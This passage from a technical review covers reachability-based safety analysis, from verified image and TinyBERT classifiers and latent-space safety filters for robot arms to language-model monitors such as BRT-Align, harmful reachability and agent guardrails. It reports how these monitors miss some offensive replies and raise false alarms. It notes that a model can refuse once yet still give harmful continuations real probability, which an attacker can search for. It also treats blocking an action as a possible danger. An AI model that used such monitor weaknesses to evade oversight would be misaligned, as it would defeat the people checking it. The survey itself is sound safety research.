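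The table gives results for networks with four hidden layers. Each pair of figures compares 100 neurons per layer with 500. The first two columns of results show the fraction of the true set that the under-approximation captured, and the last two show the fraction of the over-approximation that belongs to the true set. A figure of about 0.5 in the last two columns means the over-approximation excluded almost nothing.

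| Images | Inner share, smooth training | Inner share, certified training | Outer share, smooth training | Outer share, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.63 → 0.48 | 0.70 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.55 |
| Traffic signs | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.06 | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Small photographs | 0.65 → 0.48 | 0.25 → 0.02 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.51 |

"Smooth training" limits how steeply the activations and most layers respond to changes in their inputs. "Certified training" penalises bad worst-case outputs. For the widest networks with certified training, the method ran but gave very few conclusive results.

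The baseline did even worse, certifying no altered images in any of the 108 runs. In 105 of them, its over-approximation was the whole box. It is a weak comparison for images because it can cut only along individual pixel values, of which there are 784 or 3,072. PREMAP and INVPROP would have been stronger, but Albool and Shoukry left them out because both are formulated for ReLU networks.

They also applied the method to TinyBERT, a small language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They trained a Bernstein "student" to imitate its last block and classifier, and the student gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. They then let one word vary in each of 43 sentences. Each of the 312 numbers that represent the word could move by up to one standard deviation.

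The 43 boxes contained 6,321 real words, and the method proved that 6,320 of them keep the student's label. TinyBERT itself kept the label for all 6,321. For example, one review praises an actor's "brutal form of charisma", and its label stays positive when "ruthless" replaces "brutal".

The 6,320 substitutions inside the boxes are fewer than 1% of those possible with 21,619 candidate words and 43 sentences. Running the student 6,321 times would also have answered the question for these words, without any set computation. The proof also covers the rest of the certified region, most of which corresponds to no word. It applies only to the student, not to TinyBERT, whose first three blocks the analysis does not cover.

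### When nobody can write down the equations

Reinforcement learning can approximate a Hamilton-Jacobi value function from experience, without equations for the plant. Ganai and colleagues report such results for a system with 112 state variables based on laser range readings, and for one whose policy receives four camera images at a time. These methods still need a definition of failure, usually based on distance to an obstacle.

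Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) also dropped that requirement in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody has a usable formula for how a soft bag of sweets moves, and the cameras can't show where the sweets are inside it.

They replace the plant with a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. For the arm, they recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 safe lifts and 150 lifts that spilled.

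The unsafe set comes from people, who looked through the recordings and marked the images that showed a spill. A small classifier ℓ then learned to give marked latent states a negative score and the others a positive one. With both parts in place, reinforcement learning approximates the solution of

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, then every course of action ends in a spill, at least in the world model's predictions. This is the unavoidable set, which can't certify a particular policy. The terminology hides this in some of the later work. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), for example, calls the same set the "backward reachable set".

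### How well the filter works

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car with three state variables must avoid a round obstacle. The filter received an image and the car's heading, and they compared its results with a grid solution. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For a similar learned filter that received the true state, these rates were 1.1% and 0.8%. From 250 starting states where the exact controller stays safe, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 cases and the true-state filter in 246.

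In a second simulation, a robot arm must lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The arm may touch and tilt them, so a rule against collisions would be too strict. In one failed run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%. Another learned filter had a failure rate of 22%, but only with a setting at which the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

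On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy that lifts the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, it spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four, losing a single sweet in three of them and about a quarter of the bag in the other. Four failures in 15 runs are consistent with a true spill rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

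The filter still worked with a Skittles bag of a different colour or a black cloth over the table. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags and weigh different amounts from Skittles. The world model had learned only how Skittles behave. With one of the M&M's bags, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

### Why this gives no sound certificate

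Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The failure with the M&M's came from the world model. A sound method would need a bound on that model's prediction error, which is harder to establish here because the true state is not observed.

The training equation adds an error of its own. To make reinforcement learning converge, researchers solve a discounted version,

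V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

with γ slightly below one. Suppose ℓ is 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where both ℓ and V are −1. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.8 one step before the failure and −0.62 two steps before. In general it is 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵏ at k steps, which becomes positive at seven. A filter that trusts the sign of V would therefore call a doomed state safe if the failure is seven or more steps away. With γ = 0.99 this happens from 69 steps. The error is in the dangerous direction, and it shortens the horizon even if everything else is perfect. Acting while V is still somewhat positive, as Nakamura and colleagues do, gives back part of the lost warning time.

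Some world models also make random predictions, and the method then averages V over them. If one outcome has a value of 1 and an equally likely one has −0.5, the average is 0.25, so the state counts as safe even though it leads to failure half the time. The usual Hamilton-Jacobi analysis would use the worst outcome, −0.5, and count the state as unsafe.

Later work has mostly tried to fix particular weaknesses. A fixed value function handles only the failures it was trained on, so *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image, while the robot is running, of what it should avoid, and treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) conditions the filter on language instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses situations unlike the training data, and *When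 World Models Lie* (2026) addresses wrong predictions by the world model. That paper still gets its value function from reinforcement learning on a world model, with a learned classifier for failure, so even an improved filter of this type remains an estimate.

### Language models as dynamical systems

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the text so far and is then added to it, much as a policy's action depends on the current state and changes the next one. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) use this similarity to look for partial texts that lead to an offensive reply. They call the method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube.

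The exact state would be the model's stored record of every token so far, which grows with each step. Karnik and Bansal replace it with the embedding of the latest token, a list of numbers of fixed length taken from the model's 20th layer. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, which removes the randomness, and write

z(t+1) = f(z(t)).

Such an f need not exist, because the embedding reflects only some of the earlier text, and two texts with the same embedding could continue differently. Recurrent networks pose the same difficulty, which Zhang and Xu avoided by tracking the first state and the later one together. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their description is only partially observable, but they then treat z as the whole state in the reachability argument.

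The unsafe set consists of texts that a classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, rates as at least 50% likely to be offensive. Misinformation or help with a crime therefore counts as a failure only if the classifier also rates the text as offensive.

Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the embeddings from which no intervention prevents failure, which is the unavoidable tube. But their value function takes the lowest score along the text the model would write without intervention, which corresponds to the tube of a fixed policy. That tube is more useful for monitoring a given model. They fit the value function with a large two-layer network in two ways. One uses the discounted equation and so learns from every step of the reply, while the other learns only whether the finished reply is offensive.

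### Flagging and steering replies

The comparison includes two earlier methods that also treat generation as a dynamical system. SAP represents safe replies as a polytope in embedding space, and RE-Control learns a value function and adjusts the embeddings to increase the predicted value. The monitors performed as follows on Llama2-7b.

| Monitor | Offensive replies flagged | Inoffensive replies passed |
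|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, learning from every step | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, learning from the end | 96.0% | 84.0% |

The two baselines are useless as monitors here, since one flags nearly everything and the other nothing. BRT-Align is clearly better, but its learned tube is not an over-approximation, because it misses 1.5% of the offensive replies. It also raises many false alarms. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to the BeaverTails test set are offensive, and at that rate about three in five alarms from the more cautious version would be false.

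Karnik and Bansal report that this version gives an average advance warning of 7 to 10 tokens. Across five models, its first correct alarm came between the 7th and 13th token of the reply, earlier than the other version's. That measure favours a monitor that raises alarms too readily, since one that always raised the alarm at the first token would score best.

The method can also steer the reply. When the value drops to a threshold, it tries small random changes to the embedding and keeps the one with the highest value. The next table shows how often steering made a reply inoffensive when the prompt would otherwise have produced an offensive one. In the table, BRT-Align is the version that learns from every step.

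| Language model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

It was also faster than both baselines on every model, because it tries random changes instead of computing gradients. But between 15% and 46% of the offensive replies stayed offensive. The same classifier was used to label the training data and score the results, so some of the improvement may come from replies that this classifier wrongly rates as inoffensive. Replies also became less closely related to their prompts. One steered reply included a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

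The assumption that the model always picks the most likely token also matters, because chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) accounts for this randomness by defining "harmful reachability" as the probability that a randomly sampled continuation of a prompt, up to a given length, is judged harmful. A model may refuse in the one reply that a tester sees and still give harmful continuations a significant probability, and an attacker can search for them. Harmful reachability is calculated forward from a prompt and does not produce a set of dangerous states. The state is the whole text so far, so it leaves out no history, but there are far too many states for backward analysis. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

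*BarrierSteer* (2026) instead applies control barrier functions to the model's internal states. A learned classifier defines the safe region, and the method makes local corrections during generation to keep those states inside it. This avoids computing backward through many steps, but the safe region is again only as accurate as the classifier.

### Guardrails for agents

Language models that act for their users can do harm without writing anything offensive. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore defines failure by what happens in the world. For a shopping assistant, the unsafe set might contain every bank balance below the user's monthly living costs, so the distance to failure is an amount of money. This is much closer to an ordinary reachability problem than scoring text for offensiveness, because the meaning of the unsafe set doesn't depend on a text classifier.

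Pandya and colleagues study a language-model agent that receives only text, such as a web page or a description of traffic. They use the agent's recent observations and actions as the latent state, and train a second language model as a guardrail by reinforcement learning on the discounted equation. The guardrail estimates whether a proposed action will leave the agent unable to avoid failure, and substitutes a safer action if it will. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so it can be used with different agents.

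Most guardrails block an action that looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking can be dangerous too, as when an agent refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed. Their filter therefore has a fallback action for such cases, as a Hamilton-Jacobi filter does. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, they report that it detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

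Pandya and colleagues again approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, so we can't conclude anything about the agent alone from the result. The result also depends on what the text reveals. One description of a road can fit several real situations, some safe and some not, but they assume for simplicity that each latent state corresponds to a single state of the world. A robust version would have to treat the agent's state as unsafe if any of the situations it might be in is unsafe. They note that the mathematics for this exists, but it would require a reliable list of those situations, which a language model's summary of its own conversation does not provide.
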